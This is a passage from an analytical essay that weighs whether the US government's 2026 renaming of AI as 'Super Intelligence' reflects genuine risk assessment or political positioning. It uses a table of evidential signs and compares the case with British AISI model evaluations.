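When governments and companies with different interests study similar evidence and reach the same conclusion, no single interest explains their agreement. China, Britain, Anthropic and Senator Sanders want very different things from AI, but all have warned that people could lose control of it. In July Obernolte, a member of Trump's party, cited the attack on Hugging Face as a "loss of control" that made the testing centre's work urgent.

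All of them made these warnings without adopting Trump's name for the technology. Chinese officials kept to "AI" at the September summit. Even people on the American right objected when Trump attacked a Fox News presenter over her vocabulary. IBTimes UK reports that Brit Hume, the channel's chief political analyst, defended her right to choose her own words, and that the radio host Erick Erickson mocked the change. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman, wrote "Artificial Intelligence" five times in one post. They were objecting to being told which words to use, which does not show what they think of the technology's dangers. The name therefore has very little support, unlike the warnings, which people with opposing interests share.

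Agreement can mislead when everyone relies on the same bad information. In 1960 the CIA, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, but all their estimates were far too high. Agreement can also come from a shared interest. An AI company and a president who has promised an AI boom would both benefit if people thought AI was astonishing.

### The American record of 2026

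The table applies the seven questions to the government's choice of the term "Super Intelligence" and to its actions that year. The question about costs has several rows because the evidence differs by policy.

| Sign | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New word picks out different things | Points to positioning | The new name covers exactly the systems that the old one covered. |
| Harm, mechanism, time and confidence | Points to positioning | Trump justified the name by AI's promise and power and mentioned no harm. |
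| Same message to every audience | Points to positioning | Officials discussed risks with companies and ordered secret tests, but praised the technology in public. |
| Timing | Does not discriminate | The name came after a series of AI attacks and just before a summit and an election. |
| Author | Points to positioning | Trump tested names on his followers and asked for a definition afterwards. |
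| Costs: holding back Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | Points to assessment | Officials delayed leading American products in the middle of a race they wanted to win. |
| Costs: chip sales to China | Does not discriminate | Selling older chips and withholding the best suits moderate fear of China as well as commercial interest. |
| Costs: testing budget and staff | Points to positioning | The civilian testing centre got a new name without more money or a permanent leader. |
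| Costs: refusing compulsory licences | Does not discriminate | A government that feared China would refuse them, and so would one that feared nothing. |
| Costs: military adoption | Does not discriminate | Armed forces want powerful tools whether or not they are afraid of them. |
| Agreement among rivals, allies and opponents | Points to positioning | People with opposing interests share many of the worries but express them without the new name. |

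Counting the rows does not settle the question, because several describe a single decision by one man and so are not independent, and one act that requires sacrifice can outweigh several clues from wording. The row that points to assessment concerns what officials did in June, when they were still saying "AI". It is good evidence that some of them feared what advanced models could do to computer systems, but much weaker evidence that Trump chose the name three months later to express that fear.

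### A British evaluation for comparison

Developers publish a document, often called a system card, with each major model to describe what it can do and what could go wrong. Transformer reports that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found. Neither lists any from the American centre.

AISI's findings about GPT-5.6 concern one named system and depend on what the testers found, whereas American officials would have called the model Super Intelligence whatever the tests showed. A vulnerability is also a specific weakness that other engineers can look for and OpenAI can try to repair. Technical specialists do the testing when a company has a new model ready, regardless of when the next election is. OpenAI published the findings for its customers although it would presumably have preferred a clean result, which is a kind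 of agreement between parties with different interests.

The comparison favours Britain less on costs. Finding faults in American products takes a good deal of public money but does little commercial damage to a country with few frontier companies of its own. AISI also has no power to stop a release. Its standing would be easier to judge if it had published a damaging result about an important British company.

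An evaluation of this kind isn't a complete threat assessment, because finding a weakness in a model doesn't show who wants to exploit it or how likely they are to succeed.

### Secrets, divided governments and mixed motives

Much of the best evidence is classified. Outsiders know neither the threshold against which the NSA judges models nor the results. If those results are alarming, officials could be using bland language in public to avoid helping hackers, and several rows of the table would understate the case for the danger reading. Still, secrecy doesn't entitle officials to unlimited trust. Before the Iraq war, American leaders also cited intelligence that the public couldn't see, and it turned out to be weaker than their speeches implied.

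The government may also have no single belief about AI. The Treasury and the Commerce Department disagreed about chips. Cairncross wanted security officials to have more say over testing, while Sacks worried about delay. Bessent worked on defences against AI-assisted hacking but dismissed talk of human extinction as alarmist. The renaming order is evidence of Trump's views, and the June controls of the views of whichever advisers had the most influence that week. Readers will therefore learn more by asking what a named official believes about a particular harm than whether the government as a whole fears AI.

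One person can also have several motives at once. Trump could have been impressed by a briefing, liked the sound of "super", and hoped that voters, technology executives and Xi would like it too. Outsiders can separate such motives only when they conflict, as when he must choose between a name that pleases people and one that warns them. The public record of September contains one small test of this kind. Trump dropped "Supreme Intelligence" after it did badly with his followers, so their reaction affected the choice of name, but there is no public record of a danger affecting it.
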